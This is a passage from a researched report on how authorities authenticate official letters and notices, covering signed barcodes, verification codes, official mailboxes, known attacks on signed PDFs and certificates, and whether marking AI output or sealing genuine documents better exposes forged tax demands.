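4. It writes the signature after the fields, using only capital letters and the digits 2 to 7, and draws everything as a barcode. A common 64-byte signature takes 103 characters in this form.

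Suppose Martin shows the printed notice to a housing official whose phone has no connection. The app reads the certificate's code in the header and finds the matching public key, which it downloaded earlier. The key is the numbers 3 and 33. The app raises the signature, 3, to the third power and gets 27. It then adds up the digits in the fields and also gets 27, so the signature is valid. The app displays the income, 18,450 euros, and the official compares it with the one on the notice.

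If Martin changes the printed income to 13,450 but not the barcode, the signature remains valid. The app shows 18,450 and the page shows 13,450, so the official will catch the change only by comparing the two. If Martin also makes a new barcode with 13,450 in it and copies the old signature, the digits add up to 22 but the signature still gives 27, so the check fails.

A phone can check a document's signature offline only if it has already downloaded the issuer's certificate and public key. In the normal procedure described by CFONB (2020), the reader takes the certificate authority's identifier from the barcode, finds that authority's address in an official directory, and fetches the certificate and key. A phone that has been offline for a month would also fail to detect that the issuer cancelled a certificate last week.

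An app can also read a barcode without verifying it. Scandit notes that its software extracts the fields and the signature but does not verify the signature against the French list of trusted certificates. An app that relied on this software alone would display Martin's 13,450 euros whether or not the signature was valid.

### Is the notice still current?

A valid signature on a tax notice shows that the tax office issued the details it protects, but not that they are still correct, because the office may have corrected the notice later. Since April 2023 the French tax authority has therefore offered a two-step check, described in DGFiP's *Le service de vérification des avis d'impôt sur le revenu évolue* (2023). Scanning the barcode shows whether anyone has altered the protected details. Entering the taxpayer's number and the notice's reference on the tax authority's website then shows whether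 this is the taxpayer's latest notice.

The website shows "Conforme" or "Non-conforme". "Non-conforme" means that the notice does not reflect the taxpayer's latest known situation, so a genuine notice issued before a correction also gets this result. A landlord who took it to mean "forged" might turn away an honest tenant.

The 2D-Doc barcode was designed to protect officials, banks and landlords against altered papers that an applicant hands over. A taxpayer who fears that a demand for money is fake can use it to check that the tax office issued a notice with her name and income, but she can check the bank account for payment only if the issuer included it among the signed fields.

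The same barcode can also help tenants check landlords. In 2025 a French member of parliament pointed out that a tenant has no good way to check whether a supposed landlord owns the flat. The government replied that it would add the 2D-Doc barcode to property tax notices, starting with those for payment in October 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Extension du dispositif 2D-DOC à l'avis de taxe foncière*.

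### Who uses printed seals

The French system has spread to payslips, vehicle emissions stickers, disability cards and the national identity card. About 100,000 French police officers regularly use one reader app, according to *Smart VERIFY* (2023), a brochure from IN Groupe, the state-owned company that makes the app. The brochure gives no figure for how often landlords or banks scan a notice, though the protection the barcode offers in everyday life depends on how often they do.

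A French decree of 2013 bars officials from refusing a proof of address that carries a verification barcode in procedures such as passport applications. In 2020 the French banking standards committee, CFONB, observed that outside these procedures no official text required issuers to use the barcode or recipients to accept it.

Such a barcode is generally called a visible digital seal. ISO (2023), the international standards organisation, sets out a common format in ISO 22376. A header identifies the issuer and the type of document, a payload holds the details, and the issuer's signature follows. To check a seal, software consults a list of trusted providers, the issuer's certificate and a list of cancelled certificates.

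Software also needs to know what each field means, which is difficult when hundreds of authorities design their own documents. ISO's scheme includes a separate file that describes the fields, so a reader app can handle a new type of certificate without an update from its developer. The French standard added a signed description in April 2020, after CFONB had identified the lack of automatic updates as an obstacle to mass use.

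The ISO standard defines a common barcode format but leaves the governance of each scheme to others. ISO does not intend it to replace the specifications of France, Germany or the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the rules for passports. A French app could therefore read a barcode from a German town hall but have no reason to trust the key used to sign it.

### Codes that people look up

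A verification code lets the recipient of a document check it against the copy on the issuer's server. Spain's public bodies print a *código seguro de verificación*, or secure verification code, on their documents. The recipient enters it on the issuer's official website, which returns the stored document. Spain's Law 40/2015 allows public bodies to sign automated decisions with either such a code or an electronic seal. Under Law 39/2015, a printout of an electronic document can count as an authentic copy if it carries a code that leads back to the issuer's archive.

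The recipient of a Spanish tax demand can compare the whole letter with the version on the official website. If a fraudster has changed the account number on a genuine demand, the official version will show the right one. A French-style barcode would not reveal the change unless the account number was among the signed fields.

The code has to be hard to guess, because anybody who has it may be able to read the document. A random code of 16 letters and digits has about 8 × 10²⁴ possible values. If an authority had issued a billion documents, an attacker would need around 8 quadrillion guesses to find a valid code. Numbering documents in order would remove this protection.

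A verification code works only while the issuing authority keeps the document online. If the authority deletes the document or shuts down the website, the code returns nothing, and the recipient sees the same result as for a forgery. Recipients can still check a sealed PDF from 2016 without the issuer's website, although their software may need extra evidence that the certificate was valid at the time.

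### Numbers required by law

Since 1 October 2019, India's income tax department has had to put a computer-generated Document Identification Number (DIN) on its notices, orders, summonses and letters, under Circular 19/2019 of the Central Board of Direct Taxes. Recipients can look up the DIN on the department's website. The circular treats a communication without one as invalid and never issued.

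The circular allows exceptions, for example when the computer system fails or an officer is working in the field. The officer then needs written approval from a senior official and has to state this in the letter.

Under this rule, an Indian taxpayer who receives a letter without a Document Identification Number (DIN) has a legal as well as a practical reason to question it. But a clerk who leaves out the number can also invalidate a genuine demand.

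Two Indian high courts enforced the penalty in 2023. The Delhi High Court, in *Brandix*, rejected the tax department's argument that a missing number was a minor defect it could repair later. The Bombay High Court ruled against an order without a number in *Ashok Commercial Enterprises*. In January 2024 the Supreme Court suspended the Delhi ruling while it considered the department's appeal. The government's Finance Bill of February 2026 proposed to protect tax assessments from such challenges, retroactively to October 2019, if the order refers to the number in some way.

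The department's position is understandable, because a taxpayer who knows an order is genuine can escape a large bill on a formality. But every exception weakens the check for recipients who do not know whether an order is genuine. If a genuine order can lack a number in its text and receive one in a separate letter, recipients can no longer dismiss a suspicious order because it has no number.

India's Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, prints a QR code and a passcode on each summons so that recipients can check it. The agency explained the system in a 2025 advisory, after fraudsters had been sending fake summonses to extort money. The recipient scans the code or goes to the agency's website, enters the passcode, and sees details of the summons, including the name of the person summoned. The check becomes available 24 hours after issue, not counting weekends and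 holidays. Someone who gets a summons on a Friday evening may have to wait until Monday evening to check it, and a fraudster could use that time to press a frightened recipient to pay.

The passcode and the official website let people verify the document. An ordinary QR code doesn't prove where a document came from, because anyone can generate one in ten seconds, as the French agency for secure documents (ANTS) notes in its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2020*. The fake Mississippi advisory about trail rides had one too.

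### Trusted channels

An authority can control how its letters arrive instead of marking them. Since November 2014, Danish authorities have sent letters to residents aged 15 and over through a national mailbox, Digital Post, unless the resident has an exemption. More than nine in ten people in that age group use it. They log in with their national electronic identity, and only registered senders can put messages in the mailbox. By law, a letter counts as delivered once it is available there, whether or not the resident opens it.

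A Dane who receives a tax demand by text message can log in to her digital mailbox and look for the same demand, without examining the text message. But if she downloads a real letter from the mailbox and forwards it to her accountant, he receives an ordinary PDF, which he can authenticate only if the authority also sealed it.

A secure email channel works only if nearly everybody joins. Germany created one, De-Mail, under a 2011 law. Senders and recipients both needed special accounts, few people opened one, and Deutsche Telekom closed its service in 2022. Italy's certified email, PEC, has done much better. The provider signs each message and issues receipts for sending and delivery, and Italian law gives these messages the force of a registered letter.

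Ordinary email has a weaker version of the same protection. The sending server signs each message with a key that belongs to the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, and the receiving server looks up the public key to check the signature. The domain's owner can also tell other servers to reject messages that fail the checks by publishing a DMARC policy. An October 2017 US directive gave federal civilian agencies a year to do this. The British tax authority, HMRC, credited DMARC with cutting phishing emails in its name by 300 million in 2016.

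Email signatures identify only the domain, so they do not stop a fraudster from registering a similar domain and signing mail from it correctly. They help most when the government controls a whole domain ending, as the United States does with .gov, because recipients then only have to look for that ending.

Sometimes it is safest for agencies to share records directly, so that citizens don't have to carry a document. France's COMEDEC platform lets a town hall send details of a birth record to the passport authorities or a notary, so applicants don't have to bring a birth certificate, which could be forged. In 2020 notaries made 7.49 million requests through the platform and the authorities that issue identity documents made 2.28 million, according to ANTS. A related French service checks an applicant's declared address against the records of a utility company that supplies the home.

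### Wallets and signed attestations in 2026

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that stores attestations, which are signed statements from authorities, such as "this person may drive a car". The holder presents an attestation, and the checker verifies the issuer's signature. A wallet can also reveal only part of an attestation, for example that the holder is over 18 without giving the date of birth.

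Under a 2024 amendment to the eIDAS Regulation, every EU member state must offer at least one digital identity wallet by late December 2026. Citizens will be free not to use it. An electronic attestation from the public body responsible for a register will have the same legal effect as the equivalent paper document. The regulation also bars issuers from tracking how people use their attestations.

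France already has a digital identity app that it can build on. According to France Identité (2026), by 30 March 2026 people had used it to create more than 4 million digital identities and had added over 1.1 million driving licences, which are legally equivalent to the plastic cards. Only about 750,000 of the identities had the high level of assurance, which requires a visit to a town hall. The app can also generate a single-use proof of identity, so someone looking for a flat does not have to give every landlord a reusable photocopy of their identity card.

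Wallets are better suited to documents that a person shows to somebody else than to a summons or a storm warning. Some people have no smartphone, so researchers and standards bodies are working on ways to put attestations on paper and plastic. In April 2026, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published first drafts for barcodes that contain "verifiable credentials", its format for signed statements. Authorities can't yet treat these drafts as a settled standard.

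The drafts cover two situations, which participants tried to explain more clearly in W3C's *[MINUTES] VCWG Barcodes and Data Integrity 2026-04-21* (2026). An authority can put a complete signed credential into a new barcode, much as 2D-Doc does. If a document already has a barcode with unsigned data, as in the drafts' example of American driving licences, the authority can add a small credential that signs those data where they are. The credential lists which fields it protects, and the checker reads their values from the rest of the barcode. An authority could therefore add a signature to future licences without replacing the barcode format that existing scanners can read.

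Quantum computers may make all these barcodes harder to design, because a large enough machine could break the signature schemes in common use, and the replacements tend to need much more space. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, a replacement standardised in the United States, takes 2,420. The largest QR code holds 2,953 bytes, so little room would remain for the document's details, and a barcode that dense is hard to read from a creased letter. The working group discussed the larger signatures in April and considered SQIsign, an experimental scheme with far shorter ones.

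### What each check requires

| Design | What a successful check proves | Works on paper | Works offline | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed file | The organisation sealed exactly this file | No | Yes, with stored certificates | Normally nothing |
| Printed signature | The issuer signed these fields | Yes | Yes, with stored certificates | Normally nothing |
| Verification code | The issuer holds this document | Yes | No | Which document somebody checked, and when |
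| Official mailbox | A registered sender delivered this message | No | No | That the message arrived, and possibly that someone opened it |
| Signed email | The message came from this domain | No | No | Normally nothing |
| Wallet attestation | The issuer made this statement about the holder | Only as a barcode | Yes, if the wallet and reader support it | Nothing, under the EU's tracking ban |

Checking a document's seal normally reveals nothing to anyone else, but software that checks it online may contact the certificate provider to confirm that the certificate is still valid. The provider then learns that somebody is checking a document from that issuer, but not which document.

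The issuer learns much more from a lookup. When a bank enters the reference of a French tax notice, the tax authority could infer that the taxpayer is probably applying for a loan. According to a government reply in the Assemblée nationale record, France's data protection regulator recommended that taxpayers should know about such checks, and income tax documents now state that organisations receiving them can verify the data online. Taxpayers have some control, because the checker needs two identifiers from the notice. A leaflet from a town near Paris, Ville de Gonesse (2025), suggests giving a landlord those two numbers instead of the document.

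Few prices are published. ANTS calls 2D-Doc effective and inexpensive, and ISO describes visible digital seals as relatively low-cost, but ANTS runs the French system and ISO sells the standard. Their claim is plausible for a small council, because a computer can sign a letter in a fraction of a second and the paper costs the same. Most of the expense is in protecting the key and connecting the signing software to the program that prints the letters. A shared service like the American publishing office's can spread that cost.

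A small council can avoid the cost of a certificate by printing a random verification code on each letter, but it then has to run a secure website and keep every letter available for years, including those with medical or financial details. A council with no technical staff would probably do better to use a regional or national archive. It can protect its email domain without a certificate or verification codes, mostly by changing the settings of its mail service.

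Whether small authorities take part can also depend on money. France has about 35,000 communes, and 1,272 of them had joined the COMEDEC birth-record platform by the end of 2020, though the minority of towns with maternity wards hold most of the records. The national agency pays connected communes 0.50 euros for each verification they provide to a notary. For 2019/2020 it paid 3.2 million euros to 770 communes, an average of about 4,200 euros each.

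## How do issuers' checks fail?

Forgers have beaten issuers' checks many times without breaking the mathematics behind digital signatures. They have exploited flaws in PDF programs, gained access to real signing systems and set up fake verification websites. Often they don't need to do any of this because the recipient never checks the document.

### Altered PDFs that still look signed

When someone edits a signed PDF, the program can leave the original file as it is and add the change at the end. The format allows this so that a second person can sign a contract without invalidating the first signature. The original signature stays mathematically correct even if the addition changes everything the reader sees, so the program that verifies it also has to check whether the addition is harmless.

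Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues (2019), in *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*, tested whether programs detect changes to signed PDFs. They altered validly signed files, such as an Amazon invoice, without the signer's private key. Twenty-one of 22 desktop programs, including Adobe's and Foxit's, displayed the altered content and still reported a valid signature. Their attacks also worked against six of eight online checking services. A fraudster could have taken a sealed letter from his tax office, changed the account number and sent it to other people.

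One attack added new content at the end of the file in a form that programs did not recognise as a change. Another moved the signed content elsewhere in the file and put new content in its place. The simplest damaged the information a program needs to check the signature, and some programs then reported a valid signature instead of an error. PDF had supported signatures since 1999, but its specification gave developers no standard procedure for checking them. The researchers reported the flaws through Germany's computer emergency team, and most developers fixed them promptly, according to *Shadow Attacks* (2020), a post on the researchers' blog, Web-in-Security.

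*Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) then tested the repaired programs against an attacker who can prepare the file before the victim signs it. Suppose an employee drafts a grant letter for 50,000 euros and covers the figure with an image that shows 5,000. The director sees 5,000 and signs. The employee then makes a small change that hides the image, and the recipient sees a valid signature and a grant of 50,000 euros. Attacks like this worked in 16 of 29 programs.

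Mladenov and colleagues had recommended that PDF programs warn about any content outside the signed part. That would also have flagged a legitimate second signature, so developers instead blocked a list of dangerous changes. The new attacks used changes that the programs treated as harmless. Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice released fixes, but many other developers did not respond, according to Security Affairs' *Shadow attacks allow replacing content in signed PDF files*. Later in 2021, the same research group tested certified PDFs, in which the signer permits certain later changes, such as filling in a form. Only two of 26 programs withstood every attack, which should concern authorities that publish signed forms.

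These counts describe software from 2019 to 2021, so they do not show how many of today's programs would fail. Outsiders have little chance to plant hidden content in letters that an office generates and seals in one automatic step. The risk is greater when an office seals PDFs supplied by applicants or contractors, and Mainka and colleagues published a free tool that looks for such content before signing. The issuer cannot update the recipient's software, but it could offer an official checking page and keep that up to date. It would have to test the page against these attacks too.

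### Real signatures in the wrong hands

In autumn 2021 official apps briefly accepted COVID certificates in the names of Adolf Hitler, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob. The EU Digital COVID Certificate was a signed QR code that recorded a vaccination, test or recovery. Early reports suggested that someone had leaked a private key, but the European Commission concluded that the keys were safe, according to Vumetric's *EU key management in 2022* (2021). Someone had used valid logins to the national issuing systems to create the false certificates.

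The difference determines how an authority can recover, as Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it* explained while the cause was still unclear. A thief with the key can make unlimited certificates with any date on them. The authority then has to cancel the key, which also invalidates every genuine certificate signed with it. An official app could fetch a replacement automatically, but a printout in somebody's wallet would stop working. Sending every checking app a list of the genuine certificates is hardly practical, because at 16 bytes for each of Poland's nearly 40 million people, the list would take up about 640 megabytes.

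If the thief has only a login, the authority can close the account and cancel the false certificates one by one, provided it kept records of what it issued. But the EU system apparently had no way to cancel individual certificates when the Hitler certificate turned up. Several countries added one for their own certificates, but checking apps elsewhere still accepted the cancelled ones because a fraudulently issued certificate has a genuine signature, as the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* acknowledged in March 2022.

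That month the EU adopted a shared system. Each country uploads a list of its cancelled certificates to a central gateway, and the others can download the lists daily, according to Agence Europe's *European system to identify fake EU Covid certificates*. No country can cancel another's certificates. The rules for the gateway were binding, but according to the European Commission's follow-up report in December 2022, the rules for passing the lists on to checking apps were not. By August 2022 every member state had dropped its certificate requirement for travel within the EU, so the system, adopted about nine months after the certificates' legal basis, was useful for about five months.

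The March report described a small number of fraud cases among 1.7 billion certificates, typically involving individual staff at authorised issuers. There may have been more, since a certificate for a vaccination that never happened looks like any other. DW's *Fake vaccination certificates on the rise in Germany* mentions an employee of one Munich pharmacy who made 100,000 euros by selling more than 500 false certificates. Reuters' *German pharmacies stop issuing COVID vaccine passes after security breach* (2021) reported that German pharmacies temporarily stopped issuing certificates in July 2021 after hackers created some through invented pharmacies. *COVID-19 vaccination certificates in the Darkweb* (Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues, 2021) looked at 17 marketplaces and 10 individual shops that offered certificates. Samples from one shop passed the checks of two national apps.

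A forger can also get a new electronic signature issued in an official's name. In Turkey, a criminal network used fraudulent identity papers to get signatures in the names of senior officials, including some at the telecommunications regulator and the Council of Higher Education. One defendant told the court that getting a signature had been as easy as buying chocolate. Under Turkish law, these signatures count as much as handwritten ones. Police identified 57 diplomas, 108 driving licences and four school records that the network had created with them, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkish court convicts 257 in e-signature fraud case that exposed state systems*. The court convicted 257 of 286 defendants.

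The Turkish regulator, BTK, cancelled 35 fake e-signatures and later nine more. Its *Public Announcement Regarding Fake E-Signature Cases* says that BTK texted everyone who holds an e-signature about a government web page listing the signatures issued in their name. This is sensible, but it works only after the fraud and only if the official checks the page. Authorities can also keep keys in secure hardware, log every signature, and require two people to approve unusual ones. None of these measures reliably stops an employee who issues one false certificate a day in the course of normal work.

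### Checks that lead to the forger

In November 2024, people in Switzerland received paper letters that appeared to come from MeteoSwiss, the federal weather service. The letters asked them to scan a QR code and install a "Severe Weather Warning App". No federal app of that name existed, and the code led to malware called Coper, which tried to steal logins from more than 383 smartphone apps, including banking apps. According to the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's *Caution* (2024), the malware affected only Android phones, where it appeared as "AlertSwiss", closely imitating the government's real Alertswiss app.

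Fraudsters can imitate a government service without sending a letter. In a Singapore housing estate, someone collected residents' personal details by putting up QR codes in lift lobbies that looked like the service's own. The police arrested a man, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Man Arrested For A Series Of Illegally Obtaining Personal Particulars* (2023).

Forgers in India have used QR codes to make forged documents appear to pass the issuer's check. CloudSEK's *PrintSteal*, a security company's investigation, describes forged identity cards and birth certificates whose codes opened imitations of the government's verification pages. In a Mumbai passport case, the police traced a forged birth certificate to one such site, whose address was nearly identical to that of the official registry, according to Lokmat Times' *Mumbai*. The official address has a slash after "gov.in", where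 the forgers put a dot and more words. The last words before the first single slash determine who controls a web address, so the forgers could control the site even though its address contained "gov.in". The police had learned about the site at a workshop, and a landlord or an employer would have been much less likely to spot it.

A QR code is only text printed so that a camera can read it. If the text is a web address, the phone opens whatever site the document's author chose, so a forger can link to a fake site that confirms the document is genuine.

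A signed barcode, like the one on French tax notices, avoids this problem because the reader's app gets the issuers' public keys from an official list rather than from the document. For COVID certificates, hospitals and laboratories signed the codes with their private keys, and countries exchanged the public keys through the EU gateway, according to a Council of the EU document.

This protection depends on having the right app, which is why the Swiss letters are a problem. A forged tax demand could include a convincing barcode and a link to an "official checker" that approves everything. The Swiss authorities advise people to install apps only from the official app stores. An authority can also publicise one short web address, on television and at its counters, for people to type in themselves. One checking app for the whole government would be easier to remember than a different one for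 every office. But someone frightened by a demand for money may still follow the link in the letter because it is usually quicker.

A failed check can be useful if the checker follows it up. Police in Mumbai scanned the code on a woman's birth certificate, got a message that the site could not be reached, and later arrested a 21-year-old cybercafé operator for forgery, as Free Press Journal's *Mumbai Crime* reported. In Surat, investigators traced the code on a fake certificate to the man they suspect of running the websites, according to Vibes of India's *Surat Police Busts Fake Birth Certificate Racket*. But a dead link alone proves little, since genuine documents can have one too.

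### Whether anyone checks

Usage figures for checking services leave out the documents that people should have scanned but didn't. Research on websites offers better evidence of whether people notice when a familiar sign of authenticity is missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 bank customers to carry out online banking tasks. To show that its site was genuine, the bank normally displayed a picture that each customer had chosen. When the researchers replaced the picture with a maintenance notice, 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

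The experiment was small and is now old, but a much larger one had a similar result. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, hid the verified company name that Google's Chrome browser used to show beside some web addresses. Among millions of users, most measures of behaviour did not change. People may read a tax letter more carefully than a login page, because they receive few such letters and the sums are larger. Still, it seems unwise to assume that recipients will notice a missing seal unless told to look for one.

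Even a recipient who notices that a seal is missing can conclude little from it unless the issuer seals almost everything. Suppose a tax office sends 10 million letters a year and fraudsters send 50,000 without a seal. If the office seals 95% of its letters, 500,000 genuine ones have no seal, and an unsealed letter is ten times more likely to be genuine than forged. If it seals 99.9%, only 10,000 genuine letters have no seal, and an unsealed letter is five times more likely to be forged than genuine. A rule like India's, under which a tax notice without a number is invalid, pushes offices to number nearly every notice, though taxpayers still have to know the rule.

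The results of a check can also confuse people. In Adobe's PDF software, a green icon means a valid signature from a trusted signer and a red one means an invalid signature. Yellow means the software does not trust the signer's key, which can happen when a forger makes his own certificate or when a real town council uses a provider the software does not recognise. Mladenov and colleagues note that details such as the signer's email address appear only after another click. Clearer wording, such as "We could not confirm who sent this", would help more than a coloured symbol, but an authority controls the wording only in its own app.

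COVID certificates avoided much of this problem because somebody at the airport or restaurant door had to check them. Holders did not need a phone, since the certificate was also valid on paper. The recipient of a tax demand or a summons has to check it themselves, and so needs the equipment and the skill. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 90% of American adults owned a smartphone, but only 76% of those aged 65 or over.

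People cannot read a signed barcode by eye, so a letter that relies on one alone leaves out anybody without a smartphone. They can more easily use a printed verification code, by typing it into a library computer, reading it to a clerk over the phone or taking the letter to an office counter. The clerk's phone number has to come from somewhere other than the letter, because a forger can print a false one. Phone lines and counters cost money to staff and are closed at night, when a text message about an unpaid fine may arrive.

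### Foreign and old documents

Mladenov and colleagues found that the desktop PDF programs they tested came with their own lists of trusted certificates and by default ignored the operating system's list. If a foreign university's certificate isn't on the program's list, an employer who opens a correctly sealed diploma may therefore see the same yellow warning that a forger's homemade certificate would produce.

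The EU's COVID gateway solved the problem of checking documents across borders for one type of document, the COVID certificate. By December 2022 it covered the 27 member states and 49 other countries and territories. Most of the countries outside the EU had to show that their certificates met its requirements before the European Commission formally recognised them. Countries did this because travel depended on it. The EU law behind the system was due to expire in June 2023. For ordinary paper documents, many countries use the apostille, a certificate created by a 1961 Hague treaty, in which an authority in the issuing country confirms a document's signature or stamp. Apostilles work across borders, but somebody has to request one for each document.

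A check can also fail because the document is old. Suppose a university seals a diploma in 2026 with a certificate that expires in 2028, and an employer opens the file in 2041. The employer's software must confirm that the university sealed the diploma before the certificate expired. It can't rely on the date in the file, because that date comes from the signer's own computer, and someone who later obtained the university's old key could enter any date.

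The usual remedy is a timestamp from an independent service, which signs the file's hash together with the current time. The university can also store proof in the file that its certificate was still valid at that moment. The timestamp's certificate will also expire and its algorithm will weaken, so someone has to add a new timestamp every few years, before the old one becomes unreliable. An archive can do that for its own collection, but a graduate with a PDF almost certainly won't. A small printed barcode has little room for this evidence.

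For documents that have to last a lifetime, the issuer or an archive probably needs to keep a copy and answer questions about it. This depends on the archive surviving mergers, budget cuts and changes of website.

### False contents under a valid seal

A seal shows who issued a document, but not whether its contents are correct. German pharmacies converted paper vaccination records into digital certificates, and an expert quoted in DW's *Flaws found in EU digital vaccine pass* said that a forged paper record almost always led to a properly signed certificate. Because the pharmacy had issued the certificate, checking the signature could not reveal the forgery.

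Lookups have the same weakness if someone puts false entries in the official database. The CSR Journal's *Five Arrested in Jharkhand for Creating Over 15,000 Fake Birth Records* (2026) reports that police in the Indian state of Maharashtra arrested five people for allegedly using a village council's login to add 15,569 fake birth records to the national register between May and November 2025. That is about 73 births a day for one village council, yet the entries continued for seven months. The Caravan's *One for the Record Books* describes a similar operation in which the QR code on each false certificate led to a real entry on the official website. The only visible clue was that the registrar named on the certificate worked in a different district from the supposed birth or death.

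An authority can look for such clues, for example by setting an alert for any office that registers far more births than its population could explain. It can also cancel any false records it finds. These are internal controls, and the recipient of a document cannot tell whether anyone applied them.

Issuers also put valid seals on documents that contain honest mistakes. If a tax office demands 4,200 euros instead of 420, the seal is valid whether a clerk or an AI system made the error. The taxpayer then has to dispute the amount, though she can at least use the seal to prove that the office sent the demand.

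## Should authentication rest on the issuer or on the AI tool?

AI-origin marks and issuers' checks both have serious weaknesses, so the dispute is largely about where to put money and effort. Some researchers and security agencies want people and organisations to sign authentic content. Others want AI companies to mark AI-generated content, and a team at Microsoft wants both. Most of them are thinking of photographs and video, and their arguments lead to different conclusions when applied to a document such as a tax demand.

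### Sign what is real

Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, argues that researchers have wrongly concentrated on marking AI output instead of real recordings. Even an excellent watermark on AI output is useless unless nearly every AI company adopts it, which would take an agreement among many countries, and people could still run their own models without one. Kherraz would instead sign real recordings with a chip right behind the camera's sensor. Relatively few companies make cameras and microphones, so governments could regulate them more easily than every AI model. Blu-ray is a precedent, since only licensed manufacturers get the keys that players need, and the licensing body can revoke the keys of a hacked player.

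The US digital rights group EFF argues that forgers want to remove marks that expose pictures as AI-made, while publishers want to keep marks that help prove pictures real. Engadget's *Instagram chief* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also thinks identifying real media will be more practical than identifying fake media. The incentive to keep a mark is at least as strong for official letters, because the tax office and the honest recipient both want the seal to stay on.

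The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, co-written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, suggests that organisations keep a verifiable public record of what they publish. It describes a watermark as at most one useful layer, because watermarking "is not a provenance mechanism".

In the same guidance, the two agencies say that an organisation is unlikely to gain much trust by signing its own records, and they suggest bringing in outside operators or auditors. This is a good objection to issuers' checks when the organisation has a stake in the answer. If a tax office says it sent a reminder on 3 March and the taxpayer denies it, the office's own timestamp is weak evidence, and one from an independent service would be better. But if the taxpayer wants to know whether a letter came from the tax office, nobody is better placed to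 answer than the office.

### Mark what is synthetic

The European Commission defends marks on AI output as a way for people to distinguish it from other content, and EU law now requires them. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (2024), Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, propose new obligations for media and technology companies to identify AI content. Some researchers would go further and make a reliable public detector a condition for releasing a model.

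The case for marking by the AI tool is strongest when no accountable author stands behind the content. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, criticize visible AI labels but accept that hidden watermarks can help platforms find bot networks and spam. They object to using such marks to judge a single item, because a mark records which model produced something, not whether it is true. They used AI to help draft their own paper, and a mark on it would not tell a reader whether the argument is any good. People who get used to labels may also start to trust whatever has none. With official letters, that would help a fraudster who types the letter himself.

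The European Commission's guidelines similarly state that a mark should not influence the decision on whether content is illegal. Platforms and authorities have to judge that under ordinary law, which treats a false tax demand as fraud whether or not it has a watermark.

Lawmakers also disagree about who should do the marking. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, analysed 43 bills and laws, mostly American, that appeared between 2022 and the start of 2025. Of these, 26 require people who use AI tools to disclose it. That can work for a political campaign with a reputation to protect, but it is nearly useless against forged documents, because the user is the forger. Another 14 put the duty on the companies that provide the models, which makes more sense. However, only two of those 14 mention how to detect a hidden mark, so a company could technically comply with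 the other 12 by adding a mark that nobody can find.

### Do both

The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies attach a signed record to their output and hide a watermark in the output that leads back to the record if someone removes it. It also calls for organisations to sign authentic material, including documents, and treats "certifying reality itself" as a priority. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and sells AI tools, so it has an interest in this combination, but the report openly discusses the weaknesses.

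Its advice on what to show the public is probably its most useful contribution for public authorities. Young and colleagues worry about "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. They therefore suggest showing the public only two kinds of result, a valid signed record or a watermark that recovers one. Investigators could also see weaker signals, such as a watermark that recovers no record. Under this rule, a planted watermark alone would not make a genuine evacuation notice show up as AI-made.

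Combining marks added by the AI tool is less reliable for text, such as letters, which is why Young and colleagues concentrate on images, sound and video. A printed one-page notice may keep neither a signed record nor a detectable watermark, so most of the protection would have to come from the issuer.

### A million letters

An example with invented numbers shows how much a recipient can learn from each approach. Suppose that people receive 1,000,000 letters in a tax office's name in a year, and that 10,000 of them are forgeries. AI tools that add marks wrote 40% of the forgeries and 30% of the genuine letters. Half of the marks survive, and the detectors never make a mistake.

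1. The tools wrote 4,000 forgeries, and 2,000 of these still carry a mark.
2. They also wrote 297,000 of the 990,000 genuine letters, and 148,500 of these still carry a mark.
3. The flagged pile therefore contains 150,500 letters, of which 1.3% are forgeries.

Before any test, 1% of the letters were forgeries, so the mark has told the recipient almost nothing. It has also missed 8,000 forgeries.

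Now suppose that the office seals its letters and that recipients check 10% of all letters, genuine and forged alike. Every forgery they check fails, and so do 0.1% of the genuine letters they check, for example because of a damaged barcode. The checks catch 1,000 forgeries and raise 99 false alarms, so 91% of the letters that fail are forgeries.

| What changes | Forgeries flagged | Genuine letters flagged | Share of flagged letters that are forgeries |
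|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-origin marks, as above** | 2,000 | 148,500 | 1.3% |
| Every mark survives | 4,000 | 297,000 | 1.3% |
| Only 10% of the marks on forgeries survive | 400 | 148,500 | 0.3% |
| AI wrote 90% of forgeries and 5% of genuine letters | 4,500 | 24,750 | 15% |
| People test only 10% of letters | 200 | 14,850 | 1.3% |
| **Issuer's seal, as above** | 1,000 | 99 | 91% |
| Recipients check 1% of letters | 100 | about 10 | 91% |
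| Recipients check 50% of letters | 5,000 | 495 | 91% |
| 5% of genuine checks fail | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |

Better watermarks do not help in the second row because they improve detection of AI text equally in forged and genuine letters. The odds that a flagged letter is a forgery are the original odds (1 to 99) multiplied by 40/30, the ratio of the forgers' AI use to the office's. Those odds fall if forgers strip their marks, or if the office buys a chatbot licence and writes more of its letters with AI.

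The seal's weakness is that it depends on recipients checking it. If 10% check, 9,000 forgeries go undetected, and experiments on websites suggest that many people overlook a missing sign of authenticity. If more recipients check, they catch more forgeries, and a failed check remains just as meaningful. Some recipients could check every document. For example, a bank that asks loan applicants for tax notices can have software verify each one.

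A few checks can also protect many people. If a fraudster sends the same letter to 10,000 people and only one recipient in 1,000 checks it, about ten checks will fail, and the chance that nobody checks is about 1 in 22,000. One report is enough for the tax office to publish a warning, but somebody has to report the failure, and the warning has to arrive before people have paid.

### What survives in an office

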